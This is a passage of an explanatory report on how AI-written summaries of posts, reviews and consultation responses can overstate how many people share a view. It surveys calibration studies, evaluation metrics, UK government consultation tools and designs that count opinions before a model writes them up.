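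Readers also tend to trust models too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgments with the probabilities the models assigned internally, which participants couldn't see.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's judgments |
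|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were right, but their explanations conveyed little of it. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, so a publisher shouldn't assume a longer digest will make readers more careful.

Wording that matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low, improved the calibration and AUC of people's judgments. UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, presents this as a way to help users gauge uncertainty. In a digest, though, the wording would need to match the probability that the claim is true of residents. If the model's internal confidence is 95% because the posts are easy to read, "I am sure that most residents object" would match that confidence but still mislead readers.

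### Models' estimates of what most people believe

A chatbot that answers without reading any posts relies on what it learned in training about people's opinions. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared such estimates with five polls from the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine model configurations they could test overestimated how many voters had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris. The median estimate was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two models gave figures above 80%. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller and less consistent. Giving models internet access didn't reliably improve the estimates, even though polls were easy to find online.

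In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people and 35 models about 4,407 everyday statements. For each statement, they asked whether the respondent agreed and whether most other people would. They scored each statement on how closely people agreed with each other and how well people predicted the majority view, then calculated the same score from each model's probabilities of answering "yes".

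The best models' scores correlated at 0.43 with people's. The correlation between two random halves of the human sample was only 0.60, partly because an average of 23 people rated each statement. Many models gave scores near 0% or 100%, and far fewer in between than people did. Such a model could report a modest majority as near-unanimous.

A model's estimate of public opinion depends on how researchers ask for it. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compares two ways of getting models to predict how particular groups had answered an international survey. When the models wrote out a percentage for each option, the distribution was much closer to the real one than when the researchers read off the models' probabilities of choosing each option. Those probabilities were too concentrated on one or two options. The two methods disagreed about the most popular answer on 37% of questions,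 so a model that can state a sensible distribution may still give an answer that doesn't match it when someone just asks what people think.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found a similar difference when they tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 questions about US policy. When they asked it 20 times to play one member of a demographic group, its answers made the group look far too uniform. Asking it once for the group's distribution of answers was more accurate in 77% of cases, though this slightly overstated the spread. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also reports that models reproduce a group's answers much better when asked for a distribution.

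Models do better still with relevant data. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* gives an average error of about 5 percentage points for models that had country-level statistics and opinion data. Errors were larger in poorer and less digitally connected countries. A local dispute over bus lanes probably has even less coverage in a model's training data than those countries do.

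### Summaries that convey a whole distribution

A single percentage can't describe every answer a model might give. Suppose a model is asked many times when the city opened its first bus lane, and the answer is 1998 about 70% of the time and 2001 the rest. "Probably 1998, but possibly 2001" conveys the disagreement that "It opened in 1998" would hide.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, developed a measure called SelfReflect to test whether a text conveys the whole distribution in this way. They sample 50 answers from a model, then take further answers from it and hide one word at a time. A second model predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two sets of predictions should match:

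SelfReflect score = average distance between the predictions from the summary and the predictions from the sampled answers

Lower scores are better. In the bus-lane example, a summary that mentions only 1998 would lead the second model to assign too high a probability to 1998 being the hidden year.

To check the measure, the researchers compared pairs of summaries in which one was clearly more faithful. The table shows how often SelfReflect and a language model acting as judge preferred the more faithful one:

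| More faithful summary | Less faithful summary | SelfReflect | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Key facts changed | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Complete | Some possibilities and details missing | 94% | 48% |
| Gives the likeliest answer and the alternatives | Gives only the likeliest answer | 95% | 25% |
| Says which answer is likeliest | Joins the answers with "or" | 74% | 34% |

The judge usually preferred the summary that left out the less common answers. A publisher that used a similar judge to rate digests might reward those that leave out minority views.

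Kirchhof and colleagues then tested whether models could summarize their own possible answers. Asking a model to list the possibilities, or to reason about them first, didn't consistently beat its ordinary single answer. Models trained to reason at length did no better. For 36% of all questions in a test of one large model, the reasoning approach suggested several answers although the sampled answers agreed on one. Sampling 10 or 20 answers and having the model summarize them did work, but it took two to three times as long as a single answer.

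SelfReflect could be adapted for a digest by replacing the model's sampled answers with people's posts. The score would then measure whether the digest conveys the range of opinion in the posts, including the two accounts that didn't object. But SelfReflect's samples are drawn at random from the distribution that the summary should describe, whereas the posts aren't a random sample of residents. A digest could therefore score well by describing the nine accounts accurately, even if they don't represent residents.

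Spread in a model's answers also means something different from spread in public opinion. If a model gives 1998 in 70% of its answers, the spread reflects uncertainty about a question with one right answer. If 70% of residents object to the bus lanes, the spread reflects disagreement, which a referendum could measure exactly but would not reduce. A digest has to convey both how divided people are and how uncertain the estimate of that division is. "There is a 70% chance that most residents object" and "70% of residents object" are different claims, and a summary that gives only "70%" makes them easy to confuse.

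A digest that left out its sample size would lose very little on its SelfReflect score. With a uniform prior, seven objectors among nine accounts give a 73% chance that the next person to post will object, and 700 among 900 give 78%. These predictions are close, even though the share of posters who object is far less certain with nine accounts than with 900.

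## Testing summaries for overstated agreement

Most tests of AI summaries check for invented content. A summary counts as faithful if the source supports every statement in it, and one supporting review or post is usually enough. "Residents object to the new bus lanes" would pass such a test whether 339 of 340 posts objected or only one did.

*Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* (2025) uses a language model to judge summaries of hotel reviews. The model must report what percentage of the opinions in a summary have clear support in the reviews. A summary of four complaints, each from a different guest, could score 100% even if hundreds of other guests had no complaints.

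### Counting the reviews behind each sentence

Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, proposed counting how many reviews support each sentence. A classifier, which is software that sorts texts into categories, compares every sentence in the summary with every review and decides whether the review implies the sentence. The score for the whole summary is:

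opinion prevalence = average, over all sentences, of (t × r × share of reviews that support the sentence)

Here t is 0 for a trivial sentence and 1 otherwise. A sentence is trivial if, like "It is a kettle", it follows from the fact that someone bought the product. The other factor, r, is 0 if an earlier sentence in the summary already implies this one, and 1 otherwise. Without r, a system could raise its score by repeating the most popular opinion.

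Suppose a kettle has eight reviews and a four-sentence summary. Six reviews support the sentence "It boils quickly" and two support "The lid leaks". "It heats water fast" repeats the first sentence, and "It is a kettle" is trivial, so both count as zero. The score is (0.75 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.25. Without the two penalties, it would be 0.69.

Malon scored summaries of 32 Amazon products with eight reviews each:

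| Type of summary | Average opinion prevalence |
|---|---|
| Written by people (three sets) | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Sentences picked at random from the reviews (three sets) | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Written or assembled by four existing systems | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Best-supported sentences from the reviews | 0.47 |

The average sentence in a human summary therefore had the support of about two reviews in eight, hardly more than a random sentence. Malon says this is because people can't remember and count so many opinions at once. If so, a system that learns to imitate human summaries won't learn to report the most common views.

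For the last row, Malon used a "greedy" procedure, which repeatedly adds the sentence with the most support, skipping trivial and repeated ones. The 0.47 is probably slightly too high, because the same classifier was used to choose the sentences and to score them. If it wrongly labels six reviews as supporting a sentence, that sentence is more likely to be included in the summary, where the same error raises the summary's score.

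A summary can score high and still misstate how many reviewers agree, because the metric never compares the count with the wording. If one reviewer in eight says the lid leaks, "One reviewer says the lid leaks" is accurate and "Most reviewers say the lid leaks" is false, but the classifier might well treat them alike. A very strict classifier would be no better. It would reject "most reviewers" even when seven of the eight complain, since no single review can show what most reviewers think.

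Later work has dealt with other weaknesses. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (2022) had already pointed out that generic sentences such as "the service was helpful" are likely to be faithful. They also do well on Malon's metric, since many reviews support them. *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization* (2024) therefore subtracts a penalty:

adjusted score = prevalence − 0.5 × genericness

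The penalty for genericness grows with the number of summaries of other products or hotels that also support a sentence. "Guests liked it" gets a large penalty, and "guests liked the rooftop pool" gets a small one.

*OpinioRAG* (2025) checks whether a highlight's sentiment, positive or negative, matches that of most of the evidence. This would catch a negative sentence about a feature most people like, but it would pass "everyone loves the lid" even if only 51% did. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) comes closer to testing for overstated agreement, because its instructions to a language-model judge mention how widespread a summary makes a view sound.

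### Testing each claim

A fuller test compares the share that each claim implies with the share that the evidence supports. It has four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims, each about one group and one opinion or feeling.
2. Record which group each claim describes and what share of it the claim implies. For vague wording, ask some readers who haven't seen the posts and take their median answer.
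3. Count the people who hold the view, and the people in the group whose views the evidence covers. Several posts by one person count once.
4. Subtract the supported share from the implied share. A positive result means the summary overstates agreement. If the evidence can't support any estimate for the group, record the claim as unsupported.

"Residents are furious about the new bus lanes" contains two claims, that residents object and that they are furious. Suppose the median reader takes it to mean that 70% of the city's adults are furious, and therefore that at least 70% object. Suppose also that two of the seven objecting accounts sound furious.

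| Claim | Implied share | Evidence | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts read object | 70% | 7 of 9 (78%) | None |
| The accounts read are furious | 70% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 48 points |
| The city's adults object | 70% | Nine self-selected accounts | Unsupported |
| The city's adults are furious | 70% | Nine self-selected accounts | Unsupported |

The digest would pass if a tester checked only whether the accounts object. It fails the second row because it exaggerates the emotion, and the last two because it changes the subject from nine accounts to a city. The rewritten headline, "Seven forum accounts object to new bus lanes", would pass.

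The tester should also repeat the count on the whole source pool. Suppose the 340 posts came from 250 accounts, and 100 of those accounts object. That is 40%, so a summary implying that 70% of the forum's posters object overstates the share by 30 points, even though it matches the nine accounts the system read. The fault would lie in how the system selected posts, so comparing the two counts can show which part of the system to fix. A count for each claim could also have shown whether Weibo's summaries left out the minority.

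When testing many summaries, it is better to report overstatements and understatements separately. If one summary overstates a view by 30 points and another understates it by 30, the average error is zero even though both are misleading.

This test can use the posts alone to check claims about the people who wrote them, but scoring claims about residents with the Brier score usually means waiting for a poll.

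### Changing the evidence

A summary can match its evidence by chance. For example, a system that always writes "most people object" will be right whenever most people do. A tester can check whether the wording depends on the evidence by changing one feature of the posts at a time.

| Change to the posts | What stays the same | What should happen to the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the accounts from 3 to 3,000 | Two-thirds object | "Two of three accounts" becomes "about two-thirds of 3,000 accounts" |
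| Raise the share who object from 2% to 98% | There are 300 accounts | "Six of 300 accounts" becomes "about half", then "nearly all" |
| Add 20 reworded copies of one objector's post | The same people hold the same views | The number of people who object doesn't change |
| Add 50 angry posts from people in another city | The residents' posts | The claim about residents doesn't change |

When the test varies sample size, the summary can always state exactly how many accounts objected among those it read. If those accounts are a random sample from a larger pool, the summary should also make stronger claims about the pool as the sample grows. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 81% when 20 of 30 accounts object and from 61% to 72% when 200 of 300 do, so "most accounts in the pool object" becomes reasonable somewhere between those sizes. If the posters are self-selected, even 3,000 accounts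 don't justify saying "most residents object."

Readers' estimates of the share of accounts that object should rise with the true share. To test this, the tester can show people the summaries without the posts, ask what share of the accounts object, and compare the answers with the true shares. This is better than checking for particular words, because readers interpret words such as "many" differently. It also catches a system that always writes "some people object". Such a system would pass the tests with repeated and out-of-town posts, but readers would give much the same estimate whether 2% or 98% of the accounts objected.

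The last two tests are fair only if the system receives the information it needs. A model can't discount 20 posts by one person if the software removed the account names, or exclude visitors if nothing shows where they live. If the system fails for that reason, the designer has to change the input.

The tester should run each version several times, with the posts in a different order each time, since a model can produce different summaries of the same posts. Reversing the opinions is also useful. If the model writes "residents are furious" when two-thirds of the accounts object to the bus lanes, but "some residents welcome the change" when two-thirds support them, the summaries probably reflect an assumption that people dislike bus lanes.

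### How well people and models judge summaries

Large studies of summaries usually rely on overall ratings instead of counts. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, one of the largest collections of such ratings. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions about topics such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance. A different group of 300 people in the United States answered each question. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions.

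Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on one question and judged a summary. They rated how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers gave the same task to general-purpose language models, and the correlation between the models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. The best correlations for how well a summary represented someone's opinion were around 0.30 to 0.35. DeliberationJudge, a much smaller model the researchers trained on the human ratings, reached about 0.48 on average. It took about 0.03 seconds per judgment, while most of the general-purpose models took over eight seconds.

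Part of the disagreement may come from differences among the people themselves. Only one person judged each summary from the standpoint of a given written opinion, so the data don't show how well two people would agree on the same case. If two people's ratings would correlate at only 0.5, a model whose ratings correlate with people's at 0.4 would be doing fairly well. Even so, a publisher shouldn't use a general model's rating as its only evidence that a summary represents people fairly.

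The researchers then used DeliberationJudge to score summaries by 18 models. Average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-5-Mini highest. Scores improved as the number of opinions in the input rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Varying the number of opinions resembles the test of sample size above, but the scores measure quality, so they don't show whether the wording became more confident.

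All 18 models covered minority views less well than majority views. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. For people who said yes, the score for how well a summary represented them was up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI.

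The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Across all ten original questions, the summaries scored about 0.036 lower on these opinions than on others. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was about 0.001, so group size doesn't explain the difference. The two definitions of a minority picked out groups of people that overlapped by less than 10%.

Some of these gaps are harmless. One participant used AI to help ferment kombucha, and a short summary of 1,000 opinions can leave that out without misleading anyone about agreement. If most people oppose the tariffs, leaving out those who support them would be much worse, since readers could think everyone opposes them. The scores don't distinguish between these cases or show whether a summary that mentions a minority gives its size correctly.

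Human judges can also miss an overstated sentence when the rest of a summary is accurate. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examines four widely used sets of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The researchers suspected that people instead accept a summary when most of its sentences are right.

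Five language models judged each sentence of a summary separately. The strict rule gave the summary the score of its worst sentence, while the other method averaged the scores of all its sentences. Human labels correlated better with the average for all five models on two of the four sets, and for three of the five models on the other two.

The models could have been wrong about the sentences, so the researchers checked some by hand. They took summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. Of 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unfaithful, and overstatement was one of the recurring errors. These summaries aren't about public opinion, but people could easily miss "residents are furious" in the same way when a digest's other five sentences are accurate. Asking people to judge one claim at a time should help, because an accurate sentence can't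 then make up for a false one.

### Correcting the count

A test that counts people still depends on a person or software reading each post correctly. In Malon's study, three crowdworkers judged whether a review supported a sentence, and the majority judgment counted as the correct answer. By that standard, individual workers wrongly saw support in 6.2% of the review-sentence pairs without it and missed it in 11.1% of the pairs with it.

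Suppose that 10% of 1,000 reviewers complain about a leaking lid, and that software sorts the reviews with the same error rates. It finds 89 of the 100 real complaints and adds about 56 false ones from the other 900 reviews. The total is 145, so a complaint from 10% of reviewers appears to come from 14.5%. In general:

observed share = true share × (1 − m) + (1 − true share) × f

Here f is the false-positive rate, the share of people without the view whom the software counts as having it. The miss rate, m, is the share of people with the view whom it overlooks. Rearranging gives the correction:

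true share = (observed share − f) / (1 − f − m)

For the lid, (0.145 − 0.062)/(1 − 0.062 − 0.111) gives 10%.

At these error rates, a complaint that nobody made would appear to come from 6% of reviewers, and a view that 90% hold would appear to be held by 81%. The errors cancel out when about 36% hold a view. Classification errors therefore make rare complaints look more common and near-consensus look weaker. Collecting more reviews doesn't help, because the number of false complaints grows too.

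Those error rates came from people. The best automatic classifier in Malon's study was 80% accurate, averaged over supported and unsupported pairs. If it made both kinds of error 20% of the time, a view held by 10% would appear to be held by 26%. Newer models are probably better, but a publisher should measure their errors on its own posts.

Measuring these error rates means having people label a random sample of posts and comparing their labels with the software's. With 300 posts that don't express the view, a false-positive rate of about 6% has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The corrected share for the lid would be uncertain by about 3 points too, even if the miss rate were known exactly. When a view is very rare, the correction can also give a negative number, and the best estimate is then zero. And if the software misreads sarcasm about bus lanes more often than sarcasm about kettles,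 error rates from kettle reviews won't properly correct a count of posts about bus lanes.

### Tests of government consultation tools

The UK government has tested tools that do this kind of counting on a large scale. Its Incubator for AI built Consult, which finds common themes in consultation responses and then labels each response with the themes it mentions. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a similar tool, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). Officials review the themes before either tool labels the responses.

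The evaluations use a measure called F1 to compare the tools' labels with people's. F1 combines precision, the share of the tool's labels that people agreed with, and recall, the share of people's labels that the tool also gave. A score of 1 means the labels match exactly.

In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. A later *Consult Evaluation* (2025), from the Incubator for AI, covered a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) used two designs. In one, people labelled responses without seeing the tool's labels, and in the other, they corrected those labels.

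| Test | What people did | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.82 |
| CAT, 11 questions | Labelled responses independently | 0.75 |
| CAT, seven other questions | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.93 |

The Department for Transport acknowledges that people who correct existing labels may leave doubtful ones alone, which would raise the tool's score. Different questions may also explain some of the gap between CAT's two scores, but the independent test is the better guide to how often the tool and a person would reach the same answer.

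Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In the benefits consultation, two reviewers' labels had an F1 of 0.71 against each other, lower than Consult's 0.82. The reviewers started from Consult's labels, so its higher score doesn't show that it is more accurate than a person. On responses from an organised campaign, the two reviewers scored only 0.48 against each other, and Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them. In a second round with one reviewer per response, Consult scored about 0.86. Such a large change suggests that F1 depends heavily on who reviews the responses and how.

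F1 is also the wrong measure for a claim about how many people hold a view. If a tool misses a theme in 50 responses and wrongly adds it to 50 others, its F1 falls but its count is still right. If all its errors are in one direction, the count can be badly wrong at the same F1. On one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult found one theme in 318 responses and another in 277, while reviewers found them in 250 and 329, so Consult and the reviewers disagreed about which theme was most common.

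Makinson and colleagues regard such differences as minor because the order of the themes barely changed, and policymakers care more about the order than the exact counts. That is reasonable for deciding which themes to discuss first, but a claim about what "most respondents" think depends on the counts, because 318 could be a majority of the responses when 250 is not.

The errors also vary in direction. In the benefits consultation, reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so Consult had mostly undercounted themes. In CAT's independent test, recall was 0.90 and precision only 0.71, so it often assigned themes that people hadn't. A publisher therefore can't assume that a tool's counts are too low or too high without checking each theme.

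CAT's results come with 95% intervals, which the department calculates by repeatedly drawing random samples from the labelled responses. These intervals show how much a theme's share might vary in a different but comparable set of responses, but they don't account for wrong labels. If 10,000 people respond and errors raise a theme from 10% to 14.5%, the interval would run from about 13.8% to 15.2% and exclude the true share. The department had hoped to use the model's confidence to identify likely errors, but that confidence was near its maximum for every label the department tested, including the wrong ones.

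None of these evaluations tests the sentences that officials later write. The department's guidance encourages them to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt", because people choose whether to respond and labelling involves errors. The guidance is right to avoid false precision, but many readers would take a "dominant" view to be one that well over half of the respondents share. "Just under half of the responses" would avoid false precision without implying a majority.

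## Building and training systems that do not overstate agreement

Government consultation tools count themes, but officials still write up the results. A news app that publishes thousands of summaries a day needs software to do both. It is probably safest to have ordinary code do the counting and to use a language model only to write up the results.

For the bus lanes, suppose again that the 340 posts came from 250 accounts and that 100 of those accounts object. The software could work like this:

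1. Collect every matching post, with its account, date and source.
2. Remove repeats, including rewrites of the same news story. But if 30 people each post the text of a petition, all 30 count.
3. Classify each remaining post separately as objecting, welcoming, neither or unclear.
4. Combine the posts by account, with a fixed rule for accounts that change their minds, such as using the latest post.
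5. Count the accounts and correct for known classification errors. Calculate an interval only if the accounts are a random sample of a larger pool.
6. Write a short record of the group, the view, the count, the base and how the accounts were chosen.
7. Have the model turn the record into a sentence, then check the sentence's numbers and its name for the group against the record.

The result might be "Of the 250 forum accounts that posted about the bus lanes, 100 object." If the model wrote "100 of 250 residents" instead, the last step would catch the error, because the record is about forum accounts.

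If the system had instead read the posts of 50 randomly chosen accounts and 20 of them objected, the Wilson interval would be about 28% to 54%. The code could allow "about 40% of the accounts" with the range beside it. It should block both "most accounts" and "a minority of accounts", since the interval extends below and above 50%.

Even a large shop can classify every review. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova et al., 2025) describes the system that summarizes reviews for Wayfair, an online furniture shop. A language model lists up to five aspects of the product that each review mentions, with the reviewer's sentiment about each. Merging similar names, such as "value for money" and "price", cut the number of aspects in one large dataset from 178,054 to 19,014. The system then finds the five most-mentioned aspects and passes up to 200 reviews to the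 model that writes the summary. If there are more than 200, it draws them at random, in proportion to how common each opinion is.

Wayfair has the counts it needs to show how common a complaint is. In the data it released, 17% of the 2.6 million mentions of assembly are negative. But its example summary, apparently for a blender, gives no figure for noise complaints, only "some find it a bit loud". Wayfair's staff checked 341 summaries and found no errors in 84% of them. Their category for exaggeration covered customers' overall sentiment, so "some find it a bit loud" could pass whether 2% or 40% of reviewers complained about the noise.

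The company also tested the summaries on 493,208 products for three weeks in March 2025. Shoppers who saw them were 0.3% more likely to add something to their basket. This increase gives shops a reason to publish summaries, but it doesn't show whether shoppers learned how common each opinion was.

### Merging opinions before writing about them

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, published in January 2026, tests a similar division of labour on film reviews. A language model records from each review whether the critic liked each of seven aspects, such as the plot, the performances and the pacing. Software then searches for the set of seven verdicts that disagrees least with the critics overall. Finally, a language model writes a sentence for each verdict and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

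The researchers compared this with two methods that leave the merging to the model. In one, the model received all the reviews and fused them into a summary. In the other, it answered questions about the reviews first. The test used 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each, and GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10. These are the average scores for how well a summary reflected the prevalence of each opinion:

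| Model writing the summary | Model fuses the reviews | Model answers questions first | Software merges the opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.31 | 3.08 | 6.62 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.52 | 3.05 | 6.96 |
| Qwen 4B | 6.87 | 4.29 | 6.80 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.67 | 3.99 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.83 | Not tested | 6.23 |

Merging the opinions in software, rather than asking the model to fuse the reviews, greatly improved results for the two LLaMA models, which sometimes produced programming instructions when asked to fuse. It made little difference to the Qwen models, and GPT-5 did somewhat worse with it. The main benefit is that a publisher can get about the same quality from a small, cheap model as from a large one.

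However, this method drops the share of critics who held each view. Suppose 48 of 94 critics like a film's plot and 46 don't. A positive verdict disagrees with 46 critics and a negative one with 48, so the software chooses the positive one. It always chooses the majority view on each aspect, because the total disagreement is a sum over the seven aspects and the software can settle each one separately. The paper nevertheless presents its method as an alternative to majority voting.

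The model that writes the verdicts receives a 1 for the plot whether 48 of the 94 critics liked it or all of them did. Its instructions include an example in which a 1 becomes "The movie plot is engaging and well developed." That sentence is fair when nearly every critic agreed, but it badly overstates the agreement if 46 of them disliked the plot.

Oddly, GPT-4.1 still gave these summaries nearly 7 out of 10 for prevalence. Perhaps the critics mostly agreed, since only about 40% of the films had explicitly opposing views on any of the seven aspects. GPT-4.1 may also be poor at noticing when a summary leaves out what share of critics held a view.

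The obvious fix is to pass on "48 of 94" instead of 1. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) offer some evidence in *REFER* that this would help. They gave models sets of eight product reviews or 30 political tweets and tried several kinds of instructions. The instructions that included the true number of opinions on each side produced the fairest summaries, meaning the space each side got was closest to its share of the originals. Readers still can't work out a percentage from how many sentences each side gets, so the summary should print the count too.

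### Choosing what the model reads

Once software has counted every post by the view it expresses, the model needs only a few posts as examples of people's reasons and wording. The stated shares come from the full count, so the choice of examples can't change them. Without that count, the choice of posts determines how common each view appears.

A random sample is fair on average, but a small one often misses rare concerns. If 5% of accounts mention wheelchair access, a random sample of 20 accounts has a 36% chance of including none of them.

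Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the items into groups and taking a set number from each. *Balanced and Token-Efficient Summarization of User Reviews via Stratified Sampling* (Marozzo, Belcastro and colleagues, 2025) uses it to pick 20 reviews from about 500. The software labels each review by sentiment, topic and emotion, and gives each label a quota in proportion to its share of all the reviews. If 30% of the reviews are negative, six of the 20 should be negative.

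Summaries of those 20 reviews matched a summary of all 500 about as closely as summaries of more than 50 random reviews did. A follow-up, *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026), also covered posts on X about the 2024 US election. With 20 posts, the similarity score was 0.83 to 0.84 for stratified samples and 0.75 for random ones.

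These scores compare the general meaning of two texts, so they could easily miss the difference between "some users" and "most users". The 2025 version's selection rules also fill its quotas with the most clearly polarized reviews first, so a summary may make the six negative reviewers sound angrier than negative reviewers usually are. The 2026 version puts reviews with the most topic words first and rounds each quota to a whole number, so with 20 places, any topic that accounts for less than 2.5% of the posts gets a quota of zero.

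A designer could sample rare views more heavily than their share, but the sample would misstate how common each view is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 accounts object to the bus lanes and 100 welcome them, and the system reads ten from each side. Six of the ten objectors and one of the ten supporters mention parking. That is 35% of the sample, but weighting each side by its actual size gives an estimate of 55% of all accounts.

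| | Share in the 20 accounts | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Object to the lanes | 50% | 90% |
| Mention parking | 35% | 55% |

The weighted figure for parking is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%, the same arithmetic as poststratification. A model that received the 20 accounts without the weights would probably write that opinion is divided. Weighting corrects the shares but reduces precision. The estimate for parking now depends mostly on ten people, so it is about as precise as one from a random sample of 13 accounts.

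Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, tested another way to choose opinions, a rule from voting theory called justified representation. If n people vote on a list of opinions and the system selects k of them, any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same opinion must include someone who approves a selected one. If 250 forum accounts vote and the system selects five opinions, the rule prevents a group of 50 that agrees on an opinion from being left out entirely, but it doesn't protect a group of 40.

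Suppose 200 of the accounts approve "Bring back the parking" and the other 50 approve "Keep the lanes". Selecting both satisfies the rule, and any opinions can fill the other three places. A stricter version assigns everyone to a selected opinion and divides people as evenly as possible among those opinions. Hafid and colleagues also added a preference for opinions that don't repeat each other.

The researchers tested these rules on Americans' answers to questions about protests. On the more controversial questions, five answers picked at random left over 20% of participants without any answer they approved of. The researchers' own rule typically left out the fewest people when selecting two or three answers. Picking the most popular answers did no better than picking at random, presumably because the same people tend to like all of them.

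None of their measures checks whether a summary reports the right shares. A digest that quotes one account for parking and one for the lanes represents both groups, but it makes a split of 200 to 50 look even unless it gives the counts next to the quotations. The rules also require people to vote on each other's opinions, which most forum users don't do. Even on the platform that supplied the data, participants voted on only a few opinions, and software inferred the rest.

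### Why ordinary training may favour confident claims

A count-first system still needs a model that describes the record accurately. Many publishers will skip the counting and give a model the posts directly, which makes the model's training matter more. Three common training practices could teach it to overstate agreement, though the evidence for each is incomplete.

Developers have often trained summarizers to imitate summaries that people wrote. Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2021), in *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews*, found that these summaries sometimes include phrases such as "some users" and "a few customers", which their trained model struggled to use accurately. They suggest that the training process seldom found the few reviews behind such a phrase, so the model learned to predict it from the words before it. This explanation is an inference, but a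 plausible one, because a model can't learn what "a few customers" means if its training examples leave out those customers' reviews.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer "Residents object to the bus lanes" to "Seven of nine forum accounts object", training will make the first kind of sentence more common. Peters and Chin-Yee suspected this effect, but nobody seems to have tested it with opinion summaries. Raters who could see the nine accounts might well prefer the accurate sentence.

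In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise. A model with a 47% chance of being right therefore earns 0.47 points on average if it guesses and zero if it answers "I don't know". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies this incentive to guess as a key limitation of such training. Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument about exams for language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

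The arithmetic holds for any question that a program grades this way, but its relevance to sentiment summaries is an inference. Training of this kind mostly uses problems with one checkable answer, and it is unknown whether the habit of guessing carries over to claims such as "most residents object."

### Instructions and training examples

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. Huang and colleagues told models to work out how many reviews were positive and negative, and then write a summary that reflected those numbers. This worked best when combined with another instruction, such as "Let's think step by step". On sets with 75% positive reviews, the combination reduced one measure of unequal treatment by 6% to 9% for four of the five models, but increased it by 5% for Llama 3-8B, the smallest.

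In the paper's example, the larger Llama model began its summary with "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative", while the small one did not count the reviews as asked and wrote that the product "has mixed reviews". The gains on political tweets were smaller, at 2% to 7% for sets in which three-quarters of the tweets favoured one party. Instructions are worth trying, but a publisher has to test them on the model it uses.

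Developers could also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a set of examples. To teach it about sample size, they would write pairs of inputs that are identical except for the number of people. If the accounts are random samples of a forum's users, the examples might be:

| Accounts that object | Target sentence |
|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | "Seven of the nine accounts we read object, too few to describe the forum's users" |
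| 700 of 900 | "About 78% of the forum's users object, give or take three points" |

Training only on pairs of examples that differ in sample size could teach the model that a large sample always justifies a strong claim. The training set therefore needs pairs that differ only in how the accounts were chosen, so that when 700 of 900 self-selected posters agree, the model describes the posters rather than the public. It also needs pairs that differ only in the share of people who agree, or the model might write "about 78%" for every large sample.

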